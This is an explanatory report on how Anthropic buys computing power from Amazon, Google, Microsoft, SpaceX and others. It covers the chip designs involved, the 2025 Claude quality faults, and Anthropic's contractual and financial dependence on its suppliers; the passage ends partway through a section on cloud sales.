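# Anthropic's multi-cloud compute strategy and its dependence on Amazon and Google

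## How Anthropic came to buy computing power from its investors

Anthropic is an AI company in San Francisco, co-founded in 2021 by Dario Amodei, its chief executive. Its main product is Claude, a family of language models. It trains Claude and serves it to customers mostly on other companies' machines. Two of those suppliers, Amazon and Google, each own part of Anthropic and sell AI models that compete with Claude. Their financial ties to Anthropic go back to 2023 and 2024.

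Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the three largest cloud providers, companies that rent out computing capacity in their data centres. Anthropic's multi-cloud strategy is to buy capacity from all three and from several smaller firms, and to use several types of chip. Anthropic is also a standalone lab, meaning that it develops leading models without belonging to a group with a large cloud, chip or consumer business. Google, which is both a supplier to Anthropic and a shareholder in it, has all of these businesses.

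### What compute is, and why companies state it in gigawatts

Compute is the computing capacity that a developer uses to train AI models and run them for customers. Training gradually adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Running the model takes further arithmetic for every word it produces. Most of this work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, and AI chips do many of these multiplications at once. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known AI chips. Google designs its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), with the semiconductor company Broadcom. Amazon designs the Trainium chip and offers it through its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS).

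A lab that runs short of chips has to delay its next model, ration the current one, or both. Anthropic admitted in April 2026 that growth in consumer use had hurt Claude's reliability at peak hours. Computing power is also expensive relative to Anthropic's revenue. In the first half of 2025, the company spent roughly two dollars on computing capacity and related infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026 the cost had reached $9.9 billion, but revenue had grown faster, and compute took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, as the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Amended*.

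Capacity on this scale is easier to compare in electrical power than in number of chips, because a TPU and a Trainium chip do different amounts of work. Power is also often the real limit, since a data centre's power supply determines how many chips it can run and cool. One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A deal of October 2025 was for up to a million TPUs and "well over a gigawatt". If the two figures describe the same machines, each chip accounts for more than a kilowatt, including cooling and networking. Power is a less reliable measure across years, because newer chips usually do more work per watt. A gigawatt of capacity that opens in 2030 should therefore provide more compute than one that opened in 2025.

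### Cash and chips from the same companies, 2023 to 2025

Amazon first invested in 2023 and had committed about $8 billion by the end of 2024. It paid in instalments, some after 2024 (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). Its holding now consists of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and non-voting preferred stock. The clearest public measure of Google's early investments is the resulting stake, which was roughly 14% of Anthropic according to court documents cited by Nolan.

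Cloud providers appealed to a young lab because they could supply both money and machines. In return, they got a stake in a rising model developer and a demanding customer for the chips they designed. They have advertised Anthropic's use of those chips ever since. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, presented Anthropic's later orders as proof of progress on Trainium. The investors mostly did not get voting rights. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public, describes the holders of Anthropic's non-voting Class N stock as "primarily strategic business partners".

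Much larger purchases began on October 23, 2025, when Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would have access to up to one million TPUs, with well over a gigawatt of capacity coming online in 2026. Anthropic valued the expansion at "tens of billions of dollars." Its stated reasons were price for performance, efficiency and its earlier experience with the chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic strikes multibillion-dollar deal with Google to access a million TPUs* (2025).

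Less than four weeks later, on November 18, Anthropic added Microsoft as its third cloud provider. It committed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and to contract for up to 1 GW of additional capacity (Anthropic 2025). The machines would use Nvidia chips. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to CRN's *Amazon-Backed Anthropic Inks Microsoft, Nvidia Deals*. Even at their maximum, the two investments would equal only half of what Anthropic had agreed to spend on Azure. The investment valued Anthropic at $350 billion, up from $183 billion two months earlier, according to The AI Track's *Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic Announce $30B Compute Deal and Strategic Alliance*.

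### The expansion of 2026

Demand then grew faster than Anthropic had planned for. Its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April 2026. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the rush for computing power to unexpected demand for two products, Claude Code and Cowork.

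On April 6 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, called this the company's most significant compute commitment to date, but Anthropic gave no price. The investor site inter.capital puts Broadcom's supply at about 3.5 GW between 2027 and 2031. Broadcom also lends to Anthropic. Under an agreement that took effect on March 31, it accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash for chip rent, normally at 9% interest, according to contracts attached to the S-1 and reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

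The Amazon agreement followed two weeks later. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years, and secured up to 5 GW of capacity for training and running Claude. The order covers Trainium2 through Trainium4 and Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. Anthropic expected nearly 1 GW before the end of 2026, so most of the capacity would come later. Amazon invested $5 billion immediately, with up to $20 billion more to follow. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) described the deal as a signal that Anthropic would spend heavily on infrastructure, and called compute "the currency of the AI race".

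Google made a larger offer, also in April, of up to $40 billion, with $10 billion immediately and $30 billion dependent on milestones. The S-1 of October 26 gives lower ceilings for the remaining investment. By Zinner's reading, Google had bought about $10 billion of shares and would provide up to $20 billion more, while Amazon had bought $5 billion and would provide up to $15 billion more. Rijo, working from the contracts, still reports $30 billion of Google money tied to revenue targets. The reason for the gap is unclear. The firm sums, $10 billion from Google and $5 billion from Amazon, are the same in every account and so are safer to rely on.

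Later deals went beyond the three big clouds. In May Anthropic agreed to buy computing power from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also runs large clusters of Nvidia chips. The original contract was for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or up to $45 billion, according to inter.capital. By October further agreements had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity in December. The total could be lower because either side can leave early.

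AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, agreed to supply up to 2 GW. Lambda, a smaller cloud provider, signed for about $35 billion over six years. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors notes that the AMD deal depends on pricing, financing and capacity terms, and that $34.9 billion of the Lambda deal lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Akamai, best known for delivering web content, has a commitment of about $11.6 billion over seven years, which *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) traced through Akamai's filings.

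| Date | Partner | Money into Anthropic | Anthropic's spending | Chips | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Amazon | About $8bn, paid in instalments | – | – | – |
| From 2023 | Google | Stake of roughly 14% | – | – | – |
| Oct 2025 | Google | – | "Tens of billions" | TPU | Up to 1 million chips; well over 1 GW in 2026 |
| Nov 2025 | Microsoft, Nvidia | Up to $5bn and up to $10bn | $30bn | Nvidia GPUs | Up to 1 GW in addition to the $30bn |
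| Apr 2026 | Google, Broadcom | – | No price given | TPU | "Multiple gigawatts" from 2027 |
| Apr 2026 | Amazon | $5bn, then up to $20bn | More than $100bn over ten years | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Up to 5 GW |
| Apr 2026 | Google | $10bn, then up to $30bn | – | – | – |
| May–Oct 2026 | SpaceX | – | Up to $120.5bn | Nvidia GPUs | – |
| 2026 | AMD | – | – | AMD GPUs | Up to 2 GW |
| 2026 | Lambda | – | About $35bn over six years | – | – |

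### From private rounds to the stock market

Anthropic always had investors besides its suppliers, and by 2026 these other investors were putting in far larger sums at a time. Its valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $380 billion in its Series G round in February 2026. On May 28, Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion Series H round, led by four investment firms, at a valuation of $965 billion.

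Anthropic then listed on Nasdaq in November. A few days earlier, it had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On November 18, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and the size at 980 million shares, with trading to start the next day. The company itself sold about 956 million of those shares, raising about $79 billion before fees. That was only a little more than the $70.7 billion in commitments it expected to fall due in the twelve months after September 30.

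By then, the early investors' stakes in Anthropic had risen in value. Amazon had invested about $13 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's accounts that the company valued its stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September.

### Why the published totals differ

Figures for Anthropic's compute commitments published within three months of one another range from about $475 billion to $900 billion. New deals explain only part of the difference.

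In September 2026, The Information put the computing deals Anthropic had struck over eleven months at $517 billion and 14.8 GW. The S-1 was not yet public, and some of the SpaceX agreements had not yet been made. In October a draft of the filing surfaced, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, broke down a possible bill of $750 billion. It included $111 billion for Google Cloud, $110 billion for AWS, $31 billion for Microsoft, more than $160 billion for TPUs from Broadcom, and up to $150 billion still under negotiation.

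*Fortune* published two totals for Anthropic's compute spending on the same day, both based on the public version of its S-1 of October 26. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) added $417 billion of signed deals to an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for further TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases.

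That "at least" is too strong. It rests on a total of $389.9 billion for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which counts SpaceX at its full $120.5 billion, a ceiling. The minimum commitments to the other three, which Anthropic owes even if it doesn't use the capacity, came to $269.4 billion. Zinner warns against this kind of addition for the same reason. He also doesn't settle how an earlier press figure for Google, $200 billion over five years, relates to the S-1's minimum of $114.5 billion over a little more than seven years, because the two may cover different agreements.

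Leases, which a count of cloud contracts alone misses, make the biggest difference to the total of Anthropic's commitments. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by June 30 Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the S-1 amendment of November 2 gave a combined total of $895.4 billion for purchases and leases, including those signed after September 30. That total is $378 billion higher than September's figure, but because it includes leases, the difference doesn't measure what Anthropic signed in between.

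The larger figure is not due soon, and part of it may never fall due. Cape Fear Advisors attributes about $213.8 billion of it to arrangements that a party can terminate or that depend on conditions such as a supplier's financing. A further amendment on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of that before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

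The minimums Anthropic owes the three big clouds are a smaller part of the $895.4 billion than headlines suggest. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists them from the November 2 amendment as $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Amazon and Google together account for about a quarter of the total. This understates Google's share, because Anthropic also gets Google-designed TPUs through Broadcom.

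## What diversification across clouds and chips achieves and what it does not

The Broadcom agreement gives Anthropic another supplier but not another type of chip. The TPUs Anthropic leases through Broadcom are the same Google design it rents from Google Cloud, so a flaw in that design or its software would affect both. The number of suppliers can therefore overstate how well Anthropic has spread its risk, which depends on how many cloud providers and chip designs it uses and how many independent companies make the chips and their parts.

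### Clouds, chip designs and factories

Several of Anthropic's providers offer the same chips. Microsoft and SpaceX both supply Nvidia GPUs, so software written for one provider's machines should run on the other's with little change, but a defect in Nvidia's chips could affect both. Google offers several designs in one cloud. It rents out TPUs and is adding Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks*. AMD's GPUs will give Anthropic another design when they start to arrive in the first half of 2027, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reports.

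There is much less variety further up the supply chain. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes Google's newest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3, and the leading GPUs of Nvidia and AMD. All of these chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it.

The designs also compete for the same factory lines. Tom's Hardware reports that MediaTek, which has joined Broadcom as a design partner for TPUs, initially booked 20,000 wafers of TSMC's capacity for joining processors to memory and could need 150,000 by 2027. Nvidia uses the same process for its GPUs, so when capacity is short, making more TPUs can mean making fewer GPUs. An earthquake that stopped TSMC's plants would delay new chips of every design Anthropic uses, whichever cloud it rents them from.

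Anthropic confirmed in August that it plans to develop its own chip, according to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026). Martindale (2026) writes in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs* that Samsung is the reported manufacturer. If Samsung makes it, the chip would give Anthropic a source of processors outside TSMC, but only for inference (running finished models), and only once the chip exists.

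### How the chips differ

A chip's arithmetic speed, measured in petaflops (millions of billions of calculations per second), limits how fast it can run a model, but the speed of its memory is often the tighter limit. To produce each word, the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory, and its arithmetic units sit idle until the data arrives. Memory size determines how many chips a model needs, and fast links let a group of chips work almost as one machine.

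The peak figures below come from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and from the makers' specifications in AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*. The figures for the newest TPUs and for AMD come from Tom's Hardware, and those for Rubin come from its article *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Chips calculate faster when they store each number in fewer bits, so speeds are comparable only at the same number of bits.

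| Chip | Petaflops per chip | Memory | Memory speed | Chips in one system | Main software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | 0.67 (16-bit) | 96 GB | 2.9 TB/s | 64 | Neuron |
| Trainium3 | 2.5 (8-bit) | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | 144 | Neuron |
| TPU Ironwood | 4.6 (8-bit) | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 9,216 | XLA, JAX |
| TPU 8t (training) | 12.6 (4-bit) | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 9,600 | XLA, JAX |
| TPU 8i (inference) | 10.1 (4-bit) | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 1,024 | XLA, JAX |
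| Nvidia Rubin | 35 (4-bit, training) | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 72 | CUDA |
| AMD MI455X | 40 (4-bit) | 432 GB | – | 72 | ROCm |

Chip for chip, Rubin is nearly three times as fast as the TPU 8t. But Google links 133 times as many chips into one system as Nvidia puts in a Rubin rack, and a large training run uses thousands of chips anyway. The technical case for having software that runs on several machines is that the best one depends on the job and the price. Anthropic (2026) similarly says that using Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs lets it match each workload to the chips that suit it best.

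### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is a group of Amazon data centres filled with Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. The main site is in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon opened it in late October 2025 with seven buildings and nearly 500,000 chips (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Each server there holds 16 chips. Amazon explains that four servers form an "UltraServer", whose 64 chips exchange data over fast dedicated links, and that a slower network connects the UltraServers within and between buildings. Anthropic uses the cluster to train and run Claude.

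The site has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, which draws on satellite images, permits and press reports, estimates 18 operating buildings and 1,037 megawatts (MW) in October 2026. That is 2.6 times the power of the original seven buildings and suggests well over a million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI expects another 14 buildings, with Trainium3, in March 2028.

These dates are less certain than they look, because a building can be finished months before its compute is usable. Epoch AI relies mainly on how long ago a building's roof was finished to infer that it is running, and on that basis estimates that the first seven began running in June 2025. In early September, Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) doubted in *Amazon's AI Resurgence* that Amazon's campuses for Anthropic were earning meaningful revenue yet, and reported problems in assembling the Trainium systems.

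Trainium2 was much slower than Nvidia's GB200, its main rival at the time, which had almost four times the arithmetic speed and 2.75 times the memory speed. But Trainium2 was highly competitive on memory speed per dollar, once the full cost of owning and running the chips was included. Ontiveros and colleagues argue that this suited Anthropic's heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. Writing those answers depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic speed.

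They also describe Anthropic as so heavily involved in Trainium's design that Amazon's chip unit was becoming its custom chip supplier. Futurum Group's *Is Anthropic’s $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain* reports that the two companies' engineers talk almost daily. Both accounts come from analyst firms, and neither establishes which features exist because Anthropic asked for them. Anthropic's influence has not given it exclusive access to Trainium. daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon’s Trainium lab* reports that Amazon has since agreed to supply OpenAI with 2 GW of Trainium capacity.

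### What it takes to move a model to another chip

The model itself is the easiest part to move, because its trained weights are files that any of these systems can load. Researchers usually write the model's calculations in PyTorch or JAX, programming tools that leave most chip-specific details to other software. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI infrastructure, finds signs that Anthropic uses JAX. AWS advertises that existing PyTorch and JAX code runs on Trainium3 without changes. That may well be true of getting a model to run at all, but it takes more work to run it fast enough to be worth the rent and with the same quality of answers.

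The most frequently repeated calculations need short programs, called kernels, written for one kind of chip. A kernel controls which numbers to hold in the chip's small, very fast internal memory, and when to fetch the next ones. Engineers have to rewrite an Nvidia kernel for Trainium because the two chips have different internal memories and instructions. They often have to revise a kernel for the next generation of the same chip too.

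A compiler then translates the rest of the model into the chip's instructions. It may merge steps, reorder them or change how precisely the chip stores intermediate results. Every chip family has its own compiler or version of one. AMD plans to use Claude to speed up work on ROCm, its software platform, which includes such a compiler. If AI can write and tune this code well, porting should take less work for everyone, including Anthropic's competitors.

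A subtler problem is that the same model can give slightly different probabilities for the next word on different chips. Different chips and compilers add long lists of numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258. A chip that adds 1 to 256 and rounds gets 256 again, and adding another 1 changes nothing. If it adds the two 1s first, it gets 258. These differences are usually harmless, but when two words are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks and therefore the text that follows.

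Engineers also have to split the model differently for each type of chip. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 11 Trainium2 chips, 7 Trainium3 chips or 4 Rubin GPUs to hold the parameters alone. The best split also depends on how the chips are wired together, because a plan that works well on one layout can leave chips idle on another. In a group of 1,024 chips wired in Google's older grid pattern, data can take up to 16 hops to get from one chip to another. The TPU 8i's new layout cuts that to seven, which helps models whose parts exchange data unpredictably.

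Finally, engineers have to check that the model is still as good after the move. Rounding differences can change its text, so they have to compare scores over many prompts, and a small loss of quality is easy to mistake for noise.

Customer requests are easier to move between types of chip than training is, once the software runs on each type. Each request is largely independent, so a provider can send one to a TPU and the next to a GPU. A large training run uses thousands of chips together for weeks, and they constantly exchange results. Moving a run to another type of chip partway through means changing how the work is divided among the chips and checking that the switch hasn't disturbed the training.

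### Which chips do which work

Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't disclose which chips trained which model or how it divides work among providers. Anthropic calls AWS its primary training and cloud provider, which implies that Amazon has the largest role in training but doesn't specify its share. In September 2025, before Rainier opened, Ontiveros and colleagues believed that Google Cloud handled most of Anthropic's inference, but this was an outside estimate.

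Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that, of the $8.9 billion spent on compute in the first half of 2026, most went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Forlini reports from the S-1 that Anthropic's "proprietary orchestration layer", software that took years to build, assigns jobs to chips and clouds. How much work it can move at short notice isn't public.

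### The faults of August and September 2025

Anthropic's engineers have described what can go wrong when one model runs on several platforms. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults and denied that the company had lowered quality to cope with demand.

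One fault was in routing and was unrelated to the type of chip. From August 5, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model, about 0.8% at first, went to servers set up for much longer texts. A change in how Anthropic balanced traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

The other two faults were specific to TPUs. On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured TPU servers for its own service, and the models occasionally gave high probability to words that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

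The remaining fault was a bug in XLA, the TPU compiler. When Claude picks its next word, the software first narrows the choice to the most probable candidates, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this. New code exposed the bug, which sometimes made the method return completely wrong candidates. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks and may have affected other models. The routing fault is the only one for which Anthropic published the share of requests affected, so the damage from the TPU faults is hard to estimate.

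Anthropic wrote that "each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). The reports seemed to contradict one another and pointed to no single cause. The compiler bug was especially hard to find because it appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, and could come or go when engineers switched on debugging tools. A workaround from the previous December had also hidden it. Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic eventually fixed the compiler bug by using the exact method and doing some steps at higher precision, which slightly reduced efficiency.

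A lab with only one type of chip would have compiler bugs too, so the episode is not evidence that diversification causes more faults overall. Diversification does make faults harder to diagnose and gives engineers more combinations to test. One benefit was that the TPU faults did not reach customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's platforms.

### If a gigawatt arrives six months late

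The usual argument for diversification is that it increases total supply, strengthens the buyer's bargaining position and protects against failures. It also duplicates engineering work and makes testing harder. A hypothetical delay to Rainier's next phase, from March to September 2028, would test both the benefits and the drawbacks. At 888 MW, the phase is close to the right size for such a test.

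The missing chips stay missing, however many clouds Anthropic uses. What changes is how much they matter. A gigawatt is half of a planned two but only a tenth of a planned ten, and Anthropic probably couldn't get ten from one supplier. This seems to me the strongest argument for buying from many: <br>

it makes any one delay a smaller part of the whole.

Spreading orders across suppliers can also make severe shortages rarer and small ones more frequent, which is better for a company whose customers expect Claude to work every day. For example, Anthropic might be waiting for four deliveries of a gigawatt each, each with a 20% chance of arriving six months late. If a single cause decides all four, there is a 20% chance that everything is late. If the delays are independent, that chance falls to 0.16%, but the chance that at least one delivery is late rises to 59%. The average shortfall is 0.8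 GW in both cases.

To cope with the shortage, Anthropic could serve more customers from TPUs and GPUs and keep its existing Trainium2 chips for training. It could also protect customers by postponing research, which takes most of its compute. This doesn't require several clouds, but it would delay the next model.

Anthropic could also look for replacement capacity. Its first SpaceX contract provided more than 300 MW of Nvidia GPUs within 30 days, according to Converge Digest. A similar deal would cover about a third of the gap, at the market price for short-term capacity at the time. Anthropic could use such chips quickly only because it already maintains Claude on Nvidia hardware. It pays for the engineers and testing this requires every year, even if no delivery is late.

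Bargaining power would help Anthropic less during a shortage. Liang (2026), in *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power*, sees the strategy as a threat to Nvidia's prices. A buyer with working alternatives may plausibly get better terms on orders placed years ahead. But a supplier that is behind on deliveries and has OpenAI or Meta waiting for the same chips has little reason to fear losing Anthropic's next order.

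Whether diversification helps with a delay depends mostly on the cause. If Amazon is waiting for a substation in Indiana, TPUs in another state are a substitute. If it is waiting for TSMC or for memory, Google, Nvidia and AMD are probably waiting too, and the 59% and 0.16% figures above no longer apply.

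## In what ways Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google

Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google in four ways, which creates risks beyond late chip deliveries. It runs Claude in their data centres, has used their money to grow, and reaches many of its customers through their clouds. It is also affected by their decisions, such as which customers get scarce chips first. Each kind of dependence needs a different remedy. For example, selling shares to the public can replace a supplier's money, but it can't quickly replace a data centre.

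### Capacity that Anthropic must pay for

The table lists Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three big clouds, taken from its November 2, 2026 filing, and yearly averages calculated by Sean. Zinner describes the terms for leaving, and those for SpaceX.

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | Per year | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | Apr 2026 – Jul 2033 | $16.5bn | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't remedy it |
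| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 – Apr 2036 | $11.0bn | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | Nov 2026 – Jun 2033 | $6.7bn | If Microsoft does the same; also for any capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Into 2029 | About $37bn at full delivery | 90 days' notice by either side, from early 2027 |

The Google and Amazon contracts require Anthropic to pay the difference, called a true-up, if it spends less than the minimum. If Anthropic used only $100 billion of Google's capacity by July 2033, it would owe Google another $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments. Microsoft's clause on undelivered capacity may matter soon, because Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPUs it rents from other companies were delayed.

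The SpaceX contracts are much easier to leave. Their fixed periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $19 billion for 2027, at $3.1 billion a month. But SpaceX can leave on the same terms, so Anthropic could lose a large block of GPUs three months after SpaceX gives notice.

Flexible capacity is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute, about half its total, under short-term commitments at prices it called significantly higher than in its multi-year contracts. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue per dollar of compute fell from just over $2 to $1.72. Anthropic plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open.

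The expensive compute helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo notes that Anthropic also blamed a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for its donation-matching programme. Without that charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion. A price cut of about 12% on the short-term compute would also have avoided the loss.

### If revenue stops growing

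Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments to it than it has made to its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn puts Anthropic's remaining contracted revenue at about $10.8 billion as of June, while its minimum spending commitments to the three cloud providers total $276.2 billion.

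Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments, more than the $69.8 billion of commitments that fall due in the twelve months after September 30. It later raised the commitments figure to $70.7 billion. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion.

| Over twelve months | Revenue stays level | Revenue halves |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $67.8bn | $33.9bn |
| Commitments due | $69.8bn | $69.8bn |
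| Shortfall | $2.0bn | $35.9bn |
| Cash and investments left | $129.9bn | $96.0bn |

Anthropic could get through the first year even if revenue halved immediately, but later years would be harder. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, reports that about $448 billion of commitments fall due before the end of 2030. That leaves an average of about $116 billion a year after September 2027. Anthropic would run out of money around the middle of 2030 if revenue stayed level, or in late 2028 if it halved.

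The share sale in November raised about $117 billion after fees, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). With that money, Anthropic could pay its commitments beyond 2030 if its revenue stayed level, and until about the spring of 2030 if its revenue fell by half.

The sum overstates what Anthropic could pay because it puts all revenue towards these commitments, when Anthropic also has to pay staff, taxes, the clouds' sales fees and any compute it hasn't yet ordered. But it also leaves out $14.8 billion of unused credit and the savings from ending contracts early, especially with SpaceX. If its revenue halved, Anthropic would surely cancel what it could, but it couldn't cancel the Google and Amazon minimums just because it had lost customers.

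### Money from suppliers

Amazon's early investments included convertible notes, which now carry $6.2 billion of principal and no interest. They convert into about 1.84 billion shares at roughly $3.37 each. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that those shares were worth about $152.8 billion at the offering price of $83.

Amazon can't convert all its notes at once, because its agreement with Anthropic caps its ownership at 12% and Amazon chose not to waive the cap. Only enough notes for about 293 million shares converted at the listing. The rest can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. Anthropic must repay the principal on any notes that haven't converted by maturity, and Amazon can choose to collect it by withholding money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. With the shares so far above $3.37, Amazon would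 much rather have shares than repayment, so in practice the notes are closer to ownership than to debt.

The notes also account for most of Anthropic's reported losses, because Anthropic records a charge whenever they become more valuable. Cape Fear Advisors puts these non-cash charges at $94.3 billion for the first nine months of 2026, when net losses came to about $104 billion. The third-quarter operating loss, which includes computing costs, was only $567 million, compared with a net loss of $23.3 billion that Rubio-Licht attributes largely to those costs.

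The newer financing comes with conditions. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. Google offered up to $20 billion, which Anthropic could request until December 2030. That money depends on conditions in certain compute contracts with other companies and on revenue targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past, but Google can defer payment if Anthropic misses one, which is when Anthropic would need the money most. Google has since used up half of the offer by buying about $10 billion of shares alongside the listing.

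Broadcom's $42 billion of financing lets Anthropic defer chip rent but gives it no cash. The notes usually carry 9% interest, but those issued while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement carry 13%. The interest is added to the debt each quarter, according to Rijo. If Anthropic deferred $1 billion of rent for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%. Broadcom has also agreed that, if Anthropic defaults, it will absorb losses on a $63 billion chip lease funded by three banks and the investment firm Blackstone.

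A common objection is that this kind of financing is circular. Amazon buys Anthropic's shares, Anthropic spends the money on AWS, and AWS reports higher sales. Anthropic uses AWS's chips to grow, its valuation rises, and Amazon reports a gain on its shares. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon's private investments gained $62.9 billion in value between January and September 2026, mostly from Anthropic. Both companies' accounts would look healthy for a while even if few outside customers wanted Claude.

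Outside customers' spending on Claude now covers much of Anthropic's compute bill, and third-quarter revenue was well above the cost of compute. Lichtenberg estimates that Amazon and Google have invested roughly $51 billion in total, including more from Amazon than other accounts report. Even if Anthropic sent all of that money back to them, it would cover only about 22% of the minimum payments it owes the two companies. Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from its suppliers, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Claude for their own use, but Zinner doesn't give a figure for how much.

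The objection is stronger for the years ahead. Commitments through 2030 average about $105 billion a year, more than one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic's case to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth. The share sale supports that view, since only $26 billion of the roughly $117 billion it raised came from the seven suppliers that bought shares privately.

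### Sales through the suppliers' clouds

Many businesses buy Claude through their existing accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026, up from 11% in 2023. But the share seems to have peaked. In 2025, Amazon and Google alone accounted for 47%, according to a Reuters report relayed in Chinese by 龙玥 in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*.

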